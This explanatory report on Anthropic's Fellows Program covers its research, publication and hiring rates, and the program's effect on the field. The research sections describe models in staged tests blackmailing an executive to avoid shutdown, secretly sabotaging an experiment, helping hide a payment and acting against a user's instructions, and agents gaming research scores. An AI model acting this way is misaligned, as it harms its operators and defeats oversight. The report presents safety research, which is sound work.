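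Neither group could determine what happens in OpenAI's models, because the company doesn't disclose how its paid fine-tuning service trains them. Cloud, Le and their colleagues got reliable results with GPT-4.1 models through that service. Someone at OpenAI could probably find out fairly quickly whether full retraining removes the effect in those models too. Earlier studies looked only at language models, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) extends the research beyond text.

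Anthropic lists Cloud and Le as the fellows, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans of Truthful AI among the mentors, but doesn't say who had the idea. The project didn't need a lab's internal systems, since any customer could pay for the same fine-tuning and anyone can download the open model it used, Qwen2.5-7B.

### Blackmail in simulated companies

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of agentic misalignment, its term for an AI agent acting against its operator's interests to pursue a goal or avoid replacement. The fellow Aengus Lynch was the first author. The study tested 16 models, each in a simulated company where it could read confidential information and send emails on its own. In the best-known test, a model learns that an executive plans to shut it down later that day and is having an affair.

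| Model | Developer | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12%, adapted test |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9%, adapted test |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1%, adapted test |

Fortune (2025) reported the first five rates. The others come from Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail*. The researchers changed the test for those three models, so the low rates can't be compared directly with the high ones. The Decoder reported that Opus 4's rate came from a text-only version of the test and that the researchers had tailored the scenarios to Anthropic's models.

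*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that the researchers had also deliberately removed the milder options and had not seen such behavior in real use. The 96 percent rate therefore applies to one staged scenario in which the model could hardly reach its goal without doing harm, and is not an estimate of how often an AI office assistant would threaten anyone.

Anthropic staff later looked for the cause. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude 4's safety training had a gap because nearly all of it consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of a model using tools on its own. They think that in an unfamiliar and dramatic situation, Claude fell back on what it had learned from stories about AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

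Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of runs, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons. A much smaller dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice, worked equally well. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

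The Jerusalem Post reported that Claude models have had perfect scores on the blackmail test since Claude Haiku 4.5. However, Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell close to zero partly because of this training, but the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

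Other companies' models may also have been trained on the published scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario on four models and found no harmful action in any of 16 conditions. It suggests that such training may explain the result and calls for harder, less public scenarios.

Researchers still use the scenarios as a standard test. *TrustMI* (2026), a study of how to control the trust that assistants place in their users, ran the blackmail scenario and one about leaking on six open models. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) examines what an agent does when a company's interests conflict with the law, whereas Lynch's team had asked whether an agent would harm a company with legitimate interests.

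An outside group could have run the same tests, but only Anthropic could have done the later work on Claude's training.

### The 2026 follow-up with Petri

Lynch returned to the subject with colleagues at Anthropic, MATS and the UK AI Security Institute in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). They used Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic also lists among its fellows' work. In Petri, an AI auditor puts the model being tested through a simulated situation over many turns. The researchers then read the transcripts and pick out troubling ones for closer study.

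In one scenario, each model worked in a fictional AI lab on an experiment it had objected to. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models, and another model, GPT-5.5, sorted the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorized action once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Nine of the models interfered without permission but told the team about it in 5 to 13 of their 20 runs each.

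Twenty runs are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Using the 95 percent Wilson interval, as Lynch and colleagues do for their error bars, 11 in 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 34 to 74 percent. A model that showed no hidden interference in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 16 percent. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by the results because they deliberately searched for failures and refined this scenario against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in particular.

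Gemini may also have realized that it was in a test. It mentioned the possibility in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but 20 runs are too few to tell whether the suspicion made a difference.

In another scenario, involving ordinary fraud, a startup founder who was closing his company asked GPT-5.5 for help with messages to investors and with company records. In one run it helped hide a $35,000 payment to him and refused only when he asked it to rewrite old board minutes. In a second run it refused to send a misleading notice. In a third it sent the notice and later, against his instructions, warned the investors.

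Lynch did this work as a fellow, though he now lists Theorem as his employer. His co-authors at Anthropic were John Hughes and Sam Bowman, whom the program listed as a potential mentor. Outsiders could use Petri to repeat most of the study, except the part involving Claude Mythos Preview, one of the 14 models in the wider project. Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos models.

### Open-source circuit tracing

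Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski spent their fellowship on a tool for other researchers. Anthropic announced the tool's release on 29 May 2025 in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*. It produces attribution graphs, diagrams that partly show the steps a model took to reach a particular next word.

For example, if a user gives a model the unfinished sentence "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph starts from those words and ends at likely next words, such as "basketball". The features in between are patterns inside the model that ideally each represent one concept, perhaps Jordan or sports. Arrows show how strongly each feature contributed to the next.

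The features come from transcoders, small models trained to imitate parts of the original. A model's own neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things, while a transcoder has only a few features active at a time, which makes them easier to label. The strength of an arrow is the activity of the first feature multiplied by the weight of its connection to the second. Users can check the explanation by changing a feature and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

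*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper for a workshop on interpreting language models, describes the earlier tools as scattered. Open-source work had handled models of up to 2 billion parameters, and users had to build a dataset for each question. The paper's new library handles models of up to 14 billion parameters and needs a single sentence instead of a dataset. Small models run on Google Colab, so a student without a compute budget can try the method. People who don't write code can use a version that the fellows built with Decode Research on its interpretability website, Neuronpedia.

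The graphs leave out a lot. To calculate the arrows exactly, the library holds fixed the model's attention pattern, which determines which earlier words the model uses. As a result, the graph often can't show why the model attended to one word and not another. Transcoders are also imperfect copies, and the library puts whatever they miss into "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. If much of the answer depends on those nodes, the graph may miss the important steps.

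Other researchers have taken up both the library and the method:

| Work | Use |
|---|---|
| *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* | Applies the method to a model that handles images as well as text |
| *Circuit-Diff* | Compares graphs after an edit to a fact stored in a model; needs the library to compute new graphs |
| *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* | Has language models label the features, tested on 15 of the fellows' graphs |
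| *CLT-Forge* | Supports a type of transcoder that gives simpler graphs but is harder to train |

Labeling takes a lot of human time, so several groups have tried to automate it. Examples include *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), which calls the fellows' library the open-source reference implementation. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still relied on human experts for the final step. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) and *CLT-Forge* (2026) are separate tools, so the library is now one of several.

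The fellows' mentors, Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, had helped to develop the method, and the fellows turned it into software that outsiders could run on open models. The work didn't require internal access, but working with people who had developed the method must have helped.

### Hidden planning in open models

Hanna later used the library in his own research. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) examines whether a model chooses a word before reaching it and adjusts the words leading up to it. A model that can plan without writing the plan down would be harder to oversee.

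They count a model as planning only if something inside it represents a future word, causes the model to produce that word, and shapes the words leading up to it. Predicting the future word from the model's internal state isn't enough, because a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is predictable without planning.

In their simplest test, models had to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is planning to write "accountant" should write "an" next, while one that isn't planning ahead will tend to write the more common "a". The largest Qwen-3 model in their main comparison, with 14 billion parameters, got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right, whereas the two smallest always wrote "a".

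Hanna and Ameisen then changed the features that represented the planned word. Setting them to zero made models that had succeeded do worse on the "an" cases, and multiplying them by five made models that had failed do much better. Neither change had much effect on the "a" cases, probably because a model doesn't need a plan to choose the usual word.

Longer plans were rare. The researchers gave the models 985 opening lines of couplets to complete. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often represented a rhyming word early, but they seldom wrote the line to lead up to it. Anthropic's researchers had earlier seen Claude 3.5 Haiku do this, using a feature for "rabbit" to shape a whole line ending in that word. The difference could come from size or training, but outsiders can't investigate it because they can't make these graphs for Claude.

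Hanna, who is affiliated with the University of Amsterdam, did the work as a fellow. His only co-author was his former mentor on the library. They used open models and the library's transcoders. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* discusses the two conditions in Hanna's paper as a way to make claims about planning testable.

### Security projects

Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian, mentored by Nicholas Carlini and Alwin Peng, carried out the study of blockchain exploits worth $4.6 million. Their agents exploited the smart contracts only in simulation and also found two previously unknown flaws.

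Another fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic uses the method in its products and calls it a key component of the stricter safeguards for its more dangerous models. A paper reports how well the method works, but outsiders can't check how much it contributes in daily use.

### Two publication rates

Anthropic has given two figures for the share of fellows who publish, and has described the group that the higher figure covers in different ways. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a page for its graduate students, includes one of these versions.

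| Source | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's listing for the May and July 2026 cohorts | "Our previous cohorts" | Over 80% produced papers |
| University of Chicago | One earlier cohort | Over 80% produced papers |
| Rumage, June 2026 | The first cohort | More than 80% produced research papers |
| Anthropic's latest call | More than 200 fellows since early 2025 | Over 65% published work |

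If Rumage is right that the higher figure describes the first cohort, it is based on only a few people. Anthropic planned to take 10 to 15 fellows, so "over 80 percent" would mean at least 9 of 10 fellows or 13 of 15. One more fellow without a paper would have lowered the rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. That cohort also had two more months than current fellows do.

The lower figure covers many more people, some of whom have had little time to publish. A fellow who started in July 2026 wouldn't finish until November, and papers often appear long after the program ends. For example, Hanna was probably in the first cohort, since Anthropic released his library in May 2025, but his planning paper is from 2026.

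The delay between starting the fellowship and publishing could alone account for the fall from 80 to 65 percent in the share of fellows who published. If 38 of the 200 fellows had started too recently to publish, the 130 who did publish would be 80 percent of the other 162. If all 200 had had enough time, the decline would be real, perhaps because the program is shorter or because larger cohorts get less help. The overall rate doesn't show which happened. Anthropic could settle this by reporting the share of each cohort that published within a year of starting.

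The two figures also count different things, since a fellow can write a paper that is never made public, or publish a dataset or blog post without writing a paper. Anthropic's call doesn't define "published work", but the fellows' output ranges from an article in *Nature* to posts on the company's blog. Independent reviewers check *Nature* articles before publication. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* contains a small error that a reviewer might have caught. It calls 3 interventions in 20 runs the lowest rate of any model, although Claude Opus 4.7 had 2.

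People outside Anthropic can count the program's papers themselves, because fellows often note in their papers that they did the work in the program. They could also record where each paper appeared and who has cited it. The count would miss papers without the note, and calculating a rate would also require the number of fellows in each cohort. The 130 or so fellows who published have probably produced far fewer than 130 papers, since two fellows shared the credit on several of the projects above.

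A citation adds one to a paper's count whatever the reason for it. Nief and colleagues cite the subliminal learning study to argue that the effect is fragile, while *TrustMI* cites the blackmail study because it borrows the test.

### What a publication rate leaves out

A fellow who spends four months finding that an idea doesn't work may save other people from trying it, but only if they hear about the result. Null results are harder to publish, and researchers often leave them out or put them at the back of a paper on something else. For example, *Narration-of-Thought*, a paper about a method of ethical reasoning, reports in an appendix that the blackmail scenario no longer worked on four models.

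A program that advertises its publication rate gives mentors some reason to prefer projects likely to produce a striking result, which in safety research often means catching a model misbehaving. Lynch and colleagues openly say they searched for interesting failures, and that is a sensible way to find out what can go wrong. But if fellows mostly publish failures, readers may think models misbehave more than they do.

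The figures also leave out abandoned projects. A fellow who drops a weak idea in the sixth week and publishes a different one rightly counts as a success, but the figures don't show how much time she spent on the first idea. If she drops it in the fourteenth week, she may count as a failure even though stopping was right. Fellows in the newer workstreams may also do useful work that was never likely to become a paper, such as building a training environment for Claude. If Anthropic includes them among the 200, they lower the rate.

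The rate also can't show what the same people would have done without the program. Anthropic picks fellows partly for their research potential, and some arrive with a track record. Hanna had already published on circuits in language models before he wrote *circuit-tracer*, and he would very likely have written more papers in Amsterdam. EleutherAI released its own open-source version of the circuit-tracing method at around the same time, so outsiders would still have had a tool without the fellows, though perhaps a less convenient and less widely used one.

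The best evidence of the fellowship's effect would come from comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Anthropic has the test scores and interview notes to identify these applicants, and their later papers are public. Some of them will have joined MATS or another program instead, so the comparison would show what Anthropic's fellowship adds compared with the alternatives, which would also help applicants choosing between two offers.

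## From fellowship to full-time job

More than 35 percent of past fellows have gone on to work full time on AI safety at Anthropic. The company doesn't promise anyone a job, but it can use the program as a work trial because its researchers watch each fellow do research for four months.

### What a mentor learns in four months

Much of what makes a good researcher takes weeks to become apparent. In a 55-minute interview, a candidate can show that she writes correct Python, but not that she would notice three weeks into a project that her grader was scoring the wrong thing, or that she would tell her mentor the same day. A mentor who meets her every week for 17 weeks will probably see how she handles several problems like this, so one bad morning will affect the mentor's judgment less.

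The fellow also learns about the company. If she dislikes the pace or the subject, she can leave when the fellowship ends without having to resign, and the company avoids hiring someone who would have quit within a year.

A fellowship still shows mentors only part of how a fellow would do the full-time job. Fellows mostly use open models and public APIs on their own projects, while employees may work on internal systems with a large team. A strong fellow who happened to choose a bad idea from the pitches may have little to show for it. People also tend to work harder when an employer is watching, so four months of intense work may not show how someone would work over an ordinary year.

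### Research on hiring methods

Psychologists judge a hiring method by its validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and how well they later do the job. A validity of 0 means the scores are useless, and 1 means they predict performance perfectly. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarized 85 years of this research. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) recalculated many of the estimates and got lower ones.

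| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work sample (a test using tasks from the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Structured interview (fixed questions and scoring) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Job tryout | 0.44 | No estimate |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In the older estimates, a tryout predicts job performance better than a casual interview but worse than a carefully designed one, so these figures don't show that watching people work beats interviewing them. Sackett and colleagues left out tryouts because they had too little information about them. The 0.44 comes from *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (Hunter and Hunter, 1984). Hunter and Hunter also found that tryouts would be the least costly replacement if the US government stopped using ability tests for entry-level jobs.

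Much of the fall in the newer estimates comes from a smaller statistical correction. Researchers can measure job performance only among people an employer has hired. If the employer hired them for their high scores, their scores vary less than those of all applicants, which shrinks the correlation between scores and performance, so researchers adjust it upward. Sackett and colleagues showed that their field had applied large adjustments to many studies that barely needed them, because the people tested were existing staff hired on other grounds. Hiring the top half of applicants by test score reduces the spread of scores to 60 percent of what it was, while hiring the top half on another measure that has a correlation of 0.5 with the test reduces it only to 92 percent.

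The same narrowing happens inside a fellowship. Everyone in an Anthropic cohort has passed the same coding test and interviews, so those scores will not help much in identifying the best fellow. The months of work give mentors new information, which is a better argument for the trial than the 0.44 figure.

The tryouts Schmidt and Hunter described also differ from a fellowship. Employers hired people with minimal screening, watched them for six to eight months and dismissed those who fell short. Weak performers cost these employers a lot of money in the meantime. In Schmidt and Hunter's experience, supervisors also hated dismissing people, and many gradually lowered their standards to avoid it.

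A fellowship largely removes that problem because it ends on a fixed date. A mentor who thinks a fellow is merely adequate can leave her off the list of people he recommends, without having to dismiss her. Anthropic also screens applicants heavily first, so it combines a trial with the other methods. In Schmidt and Hunter's figures, adding a tryout to an ability test raises validity from 0.51 to 0.58, though adding a structured interview instead raises it to 0.63.

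Better selection is worth more in research than in many other jobs. Schmidt and Hunter report that a professional or managerial worker one standard deviation above average produces 48 percent more than an average one, compared with 19 percent more in unskilled and semi-skilled jobs.

### Internships as screening

Employers in other industries use internships in a similar way. The National Association of Colleges and Employers, a US body, surveys them every year. According to its *Intern Conversion Rate Hits Highest Mark in Five Years*, employers turned 63.1 percent of their 2024–25 interns into full-time staff, and 88.3 percent of those offered jobs accepted, which implies that about 71 percent of interns received offers.

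A year earlier, employers had made offers to only 62 percent of interns, the lowest rate in five years, according to NACE's *Intern Offer and Conversion Rates Fall, Acceptances Rise*. Interns probably didn't improve enough in a year to explain the rise. Employers' need for staff can change much faster, and a fellow's chances of an offer also depend on that need.

NACE also reports that fewer than half of new hires with no internship experience stay a full year and about a third stay for five, while former interns stay longer. These figures are often used to argue that internships help employers choose well, but people who do internships may also be more certain about what they want and might have stayed longer anyway.

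According to NACE, nearly 90 percent of eligible interns who returned to the same employer got a full-time offer, compared with 43.5 percent of those who didn't return. Employers learn more about someone during a second internship, but they also mostly invite back people they already like, so these figures don't show how much the second internship contributed to the higher offer rate.

The survey covers 284 organizations that chose to take part, so it gives a fellow only a rough idea of what is normal elsewhere. Because it has no comparison group, it can't show whether trials lead to better hires.

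### An invented example of what a trial adds

Suppose a lab has a shortlist of 100 candidates, 30 of whom would be strong hires. The rates in this example are invented. In the interviews, 70 percent of the strong candidates pass, as do 30 percent of the others. Everyone who passes becomes a fellow, and mentors then recommend 90 percent of the strong fellows and 10 percent of the rest.

| Stage | Strong | Others | Total | Share who are strong |
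|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist | 30 | 70 | 100 | 30% |
| After interviews | 21 | 21 | 42 | 50% |
| After the trial | 18.9 | 2.1 | 21 | 90% |

If the lab hired straight from the interviews, half its new staff would disappoint, compared with one in ten if it hired after the trial. But the nine strong candidates who failed the interviews never reach the trial, so a lab that relies on one might do better to make its interviews easier to pass and take more fellows.

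The result depends heavily on mentors being honest. If they became attached to their fellows and recommended 95 percent of the strong ones and 40 percent of the others, 70 percent of those recommended would be strong.

The costs are easier to estimate, since Anthropic publishes the main ones. A fellow's stipend comes to $65,450 over 17 weeks, and four months of compute at $15,000 adds $60,000, for a total of $125,450. If 35 percent of fellows join, the cost per hire is:

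$125,450 ÷ 0.35 ≈ $358,000

The cost per hire would be about $502,000 with a join rate of 25 percent and about $251,000 with a join rate of 50 percent. If a mentor spends three hours a week on each fellow and the company values that time at $150 an hour, mentoring adds $7,650 per fellow, or about $22,000 per hire. Benefits, office space and selecting fellows add further costs.

In the invented example, hiring straight from interviews brings in one weak employee for every strong one, while hiring after the trial brings in one for every nine strong ones. Based on the $358,000 figure, the lab pays roughly $450,000 for each weak hire it avoids, assuming strong and weak fellows are equally likely to accept. That is more than two years' salary at the $210,000 rate OpenAI paid residents in 2025, so the trial looks expensive if judged only as a hiring test.

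But the lab also gets four months of research from every fellow, including the 65 percent who don't join. If it would have paid for that research anyway, the hiring information costs almost nothing extra. A few hundred thousand dollars is also small for the AI job market. Fortune reported in 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's top staff signing bonuses of more than $100 million. Those offers went to established researchers, not promising newcomers, but they help explain why a company would want to find people before its rivals notice them.

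### Anthropic's offer and join rates

An offer rate is the share of fellows whom the company offers a full-time job, and a join rate is the share of fellows who take one. People often confuse the two when quoting Anthropic's figures.

| Source | Group | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's listing for the May and July 2026 cohorts | "Previous cohorts" | Over 40% received offers |
| Rumage, June 2026 | "Previous cohorts" | 25 to 50% received offers |
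| Anthropic's current call | "Past cohorts" | Over 35% joined to work on AI safety |

People also quote 40 percent as the share of the first cohort who joined Anthropic full-time. Anthropic planned the pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, so that would mean four to six people, too few to infer much about a current applicant's chances.

The statements are compatible. The range of 25 to 50 percent probably reflects differences between cohorts or workstreams, and the 40 percent is probably an average over the earlier ones. The join rate should be slightly lower than the offer rate because some fellows turn offers down. If exactly 40 percent of one group had received offers and 35 percent had joined, seven out of eight would have accepted, close to the average for US interns. But the real acceptance rate is unknown, because the two figures cover different groups and Anthropic gives each as "over" that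 percentage.

The join rate also limits how common cohorts with low offer rates could have been. If an average of 25 percent of fellows had received offers, 35 percent could have joined only if many were hired later by some other route. That may sometimes happen. Anthropic says past fellows "subsequently joined", without a time limit, so the figure could include someone who went back to a PhD and was hired a year later.

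Taking 35 percent of the more than 200 participants gives about 70 hires, which is probably too high because the 200 may include current fellows, whom Anthropic presumably doesn't count as past fellows. If 150 had finished, 35 percent would be about 53.

For an applicant deciding whether to leave a job, a reasonable estimate of the chance that a fellowship leads to a full-time job is roughly one in three, or lower if the workstream has no track record. The current figure covers people who joined to work on safety, so it is almost no help in estimating a reinforcement learning fellow's chance.

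### How OpenAI's figures compare

When OpenAI announced its Residency, it said its mentoring programs had led to more than 20 full-time hires in three years, or one in six of its technical staff. This is a share of the company's staff, so it depends on the company's size and can't be compared with Anthropic's rates.

The Scholars classes of 2019 to 2021 had about 24 members, and OpenAI ran at least two classes of Fellows in the same period. If those had six people each, like the earlier ones, about 36 people took part, and 20 hires would be a little over half. This rate is a guess because the number of Fellows isn't known, but it is at least plausible, given that OpenAI had hired all six members of the second Fellows class.

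OpenAI didn't include an overall offer rate in its 2025 claims about the Residency. The program took about 30 residents a year, so it could have supplied at most about 30 hires a year. Every resident with an offer had accepted, compared with an average of 88.3 percent among interns. A high acceptance rate would be expected, since residents had moved to San Francisco and left another field to take part.

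Anthropic's join rate of over 35 percent isn't really comparable to the 63.1 percent for interns. Many employers base the number of interns they take on how many graduates they will need, as NACE advises. Anthropic takes fellows partly for the research, and it pays for them whether or not it has jobs to fill. A fellow may also have a degree to finish or a job to return to.

### Fellows who aren't hired

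About two-thirds of past fellows haven't joined Anthropic. The company says it has supported "many more" to work full time on safety at other organizations, but it gives no breakdown of how many went back to a degree or an earlier job, joined another frontier lab, or are still looking for work.

Outsiders could fill part of this gap by finding past fellows through their published papers and checking where they work a year later. For example, Aengus Lynch, who led the blackmail study, now lists Theorem as his employer. This method would miss fellows who published nothing, who are the most likely to have struggled afterward.

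Other employers know that Anthropic hires many of its fellows, so they may assume that it judged a fellow without an offer to be weak. In the invented example, only 2 of the 21 fellows whom mentors didn't recommend were strong, and an outside employer who believed those numbers would hesitate. The inference is weaker in practice, because teams run out of openings and some fellows don't want the job. Finishing a paper helps a fellow more than a reference that explains why she wasn't hired, because other employers can judge the work directly.

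### What the program itself adds

Some of the fellows who joined Anthropic would have been hired without the program. The company looks for people who can already do research quickly, and in its listing for the 2026 cohorts it asked for people interested in a full-time role there. If, for example, 35 of 100 fellows joined, but 20 of them would have been hired through an ordinary application within a year, the program would have added 15 hires, less than half the number who joined.

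A high join rate can be a bad sign for newcomers. A lab could easily raise its rate by admitting only people it was already close to hiring, but those people need the program least. A lab that took more chances on physicists and mathematicians would probably hire a smaller share of its participants but change more careers.

Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would show how much the program raises fellows' chances of working at Anthropic, as well as how much it adds to their publications. If 35 percent of fellows and 25 percent of the near-misses were working there two years later, the program would account for about 10 percentage points. The same comparison for safety jobs at any employer would matter more to the field, since it would include people who went to universities, nonprofits or other labs.

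### What it costs the fellow

The stipend is good, so the main financial cost of a fellowship comes after it ends. Suppose a fellow has left a permanent job and would need 13 weeks to find another if Anthropic didn't hire her. With a 65 percent chance of not being hired, she would lose about eight and a half weeks of pay on average. Spread over the 17 weeks of work and those extra weeks, her $65,450 comes to about $2,570 a week instead of $3,850. If she is on unpaid leave and can return to her old job, she avoids this loss.

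Some fellows can't go long without a job after a fellowship. Foreign graduates working in the United States on an F-1 visa may be unemployed for no more than 90 days in total, or 150 with the extension for STEM graduates. A fellow with children may need health insurance from the day the program ends.

The offer can also come late. If Anthropic decides in the last week, a fellow has to look for other jobs while she is finishing her paper, the busiest part of the program. She can ask her mentor early on who decides on offers and when. It is reasonable to start applying elsewhere around the tenth week, and a sensible mentor won't hold it against her. An extension gives her more time to finish but leaves her waiting longer to find out where she will work.

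Being evaluated also affects the research. A fellow who hopes for a job has reasons to choose a project that is likely to succeed, to delay telling her mentor about a mistake, and to keep working on an idea that she would otherwise drop. She most needs to be honest with her mentor, whose opinion also counts most in hiring. Good mentors can reduce this conflict by saying at the start, and meaning it, that they will be impressed by a fellow who finds a flaw in her own result.

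Fellows may also compete with one another for jobs if a team has fewer openings than good candidates. Anthropic doesn't say whether it limits the number of offers per cohort. A fellow who thinks it does may be less willing to spend an afternoon fixing another fellow's code, even though an employer would want to see that behavior.

### Whether labs will still need newcomers

Labs have less reason to train junior researchers if AI systems can do the work that juniors start on. The most direct evidence so far comes from a study led by an Anthropic fellow, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In the study, AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten known faults in models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and susceptibility to jailbreaks.

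Five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one fault at a time. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. It kept trying for up to 48 hours. The agents could see one another's results but never saw the test questions. Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark for each fault completely hidden to check that the improvements were real. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

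Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers who averaged 2.5 years of work on AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and the humans' 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Running all five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting processors. A single human proposal could cost $1,200.

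Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was lopsided. Each human proposed one idea and couldn't test or improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, a selection that favors lucky scores. The scoring was also harsh, because a method scored zero on a fault unless it improved every benchmark for that fault. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and kept the model's general abilities intact. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours to overtake the humans.

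The summary figures make the gap between the agents and the humans look wider than it was. Anthropic says the agents' methods closed 85 percent of the distance to a perfect score on deception, while the humans' methods closed 20 percent. But the 20 percent was an average of six human proposals, and Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human one.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from and let another 30 choose their own direction. The human ideas didn't improve the results. This is more worrying for junior researchers than the first experiment, because if experienced researchers' suggestions don't help on problems like these, a newcomer's are unlikely to.

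Agents are least useful where nobody has yet worked out how to measure success. People chose the ten faults, checked the benchmarks and wrote the rules. They also had to watch for cheating, which a monitoring model found in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, and others built training data that imitated the test. The agents also relied heavily on existing ideas, and 98 percent of their methods for sycophancy used one published technique. Chen and colleagues expect people to choose or build the benchmarks, agents to search for promising methods, and people to refine the best ones.

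Other fellows have automated similar work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces model faults such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. Anthropic has also reported that its agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one.

In September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities. Companies hire human interns partly to find out whether they could do a permanent job in a few years. Automating an intern's tasks doesn't help with that, unless the company also expects to automate the permanent job.

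So far employers haven't stopped taking on juniors. Anthropic opened new workstreams and fellowships during 2026, while its AI agents were improving, and is still recruiting for January. US employers expected to take 3.9 percent more interns in 2025–26 than the year before, according to NACE's *Employers Plan to Expand Summer Intern Hiring This Year* (2026), after projecting a 3.1 percent fall a year earlier. But these figures show what employers planned this year, and a fellow who starts in January will be looking for a job in May 2027, when AI systems will be better still.

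The most likely near-term change is in the work labs want newcomers to do. Fellows have often begun by carrying out a mentor's idea and trying variations until a score improves, which is close to what Chen's agents did for $4 an hour. An applicant who wants to be useful for longer would do well to choose a project in which she decides what to measure, builds the test and finds out how a model could cheat on it.

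## Whether company-run programs weaken the field's independence

Frontier labs now train some of the people whose job will be to check on them. A former fellow may go on to test models for a government, advise a regulator, or join a nonprofit that reviews companies' safety claims. Critics fear that people who start their careers with a company's funding and mentorship will be slower to find fault with it, or will stay to work there.

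Nobody appears to have compared the later work of lab fellows with that of similar researchers who trained elsewhere. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from drug trials, tobacco research and university computer science. Some of it applies to a four-month fellowship much better than the rest.

### Who picks the questions

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's funding of medical research. In the 1950s, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer reached the public, the tobacco companies set up a council to support independent scientists. By 1986 the council had provided more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. But most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and the people in charge of the money, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that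 acknowledged nicotine was addictive. A scientist could use this money to do honest and useful work on the biology of cancer without studying the question that threatened the sponsor.

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that a funder can steer a field without meaning to, because researchers adjust their plans to what someone will pay for. They don't accuse technology companies of sharing the tobacco industry's intent, which came to light only through lawsuits.

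The companies clearly influence what their fellows work on. Anthropic's mentors pitch the projects, which have to fit the company's research priorities, and OpenAI published a list of priority areas for its safety fellows. It is harder to establish whether the companies' choices leave out something important.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) offers some evidence that company-run programs weaken the field's independence. It counted 1,527 generative AI papers from leading companies between 2020 and March 2025, averaging 78 citations each. Most of the companies' influence on safety and reliability research came from papers on alignment and on testing and evaluation, which deal with models before release. A newcomer who learns the field from its most cited papers will therefore read more about how models might behave in tests than about how months of daily use affect lonely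 customers.

Citations can also reinforce a choice of topics. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by the largest technology companies were cited more than others, but were more insular and relied more on recent work. Neither study looked at fellowships. A company may also publish on pre-release testing because it has unreleased models to test. Anthropic has since opened its economics and policy workstream, whose fellows can study what happens after release.

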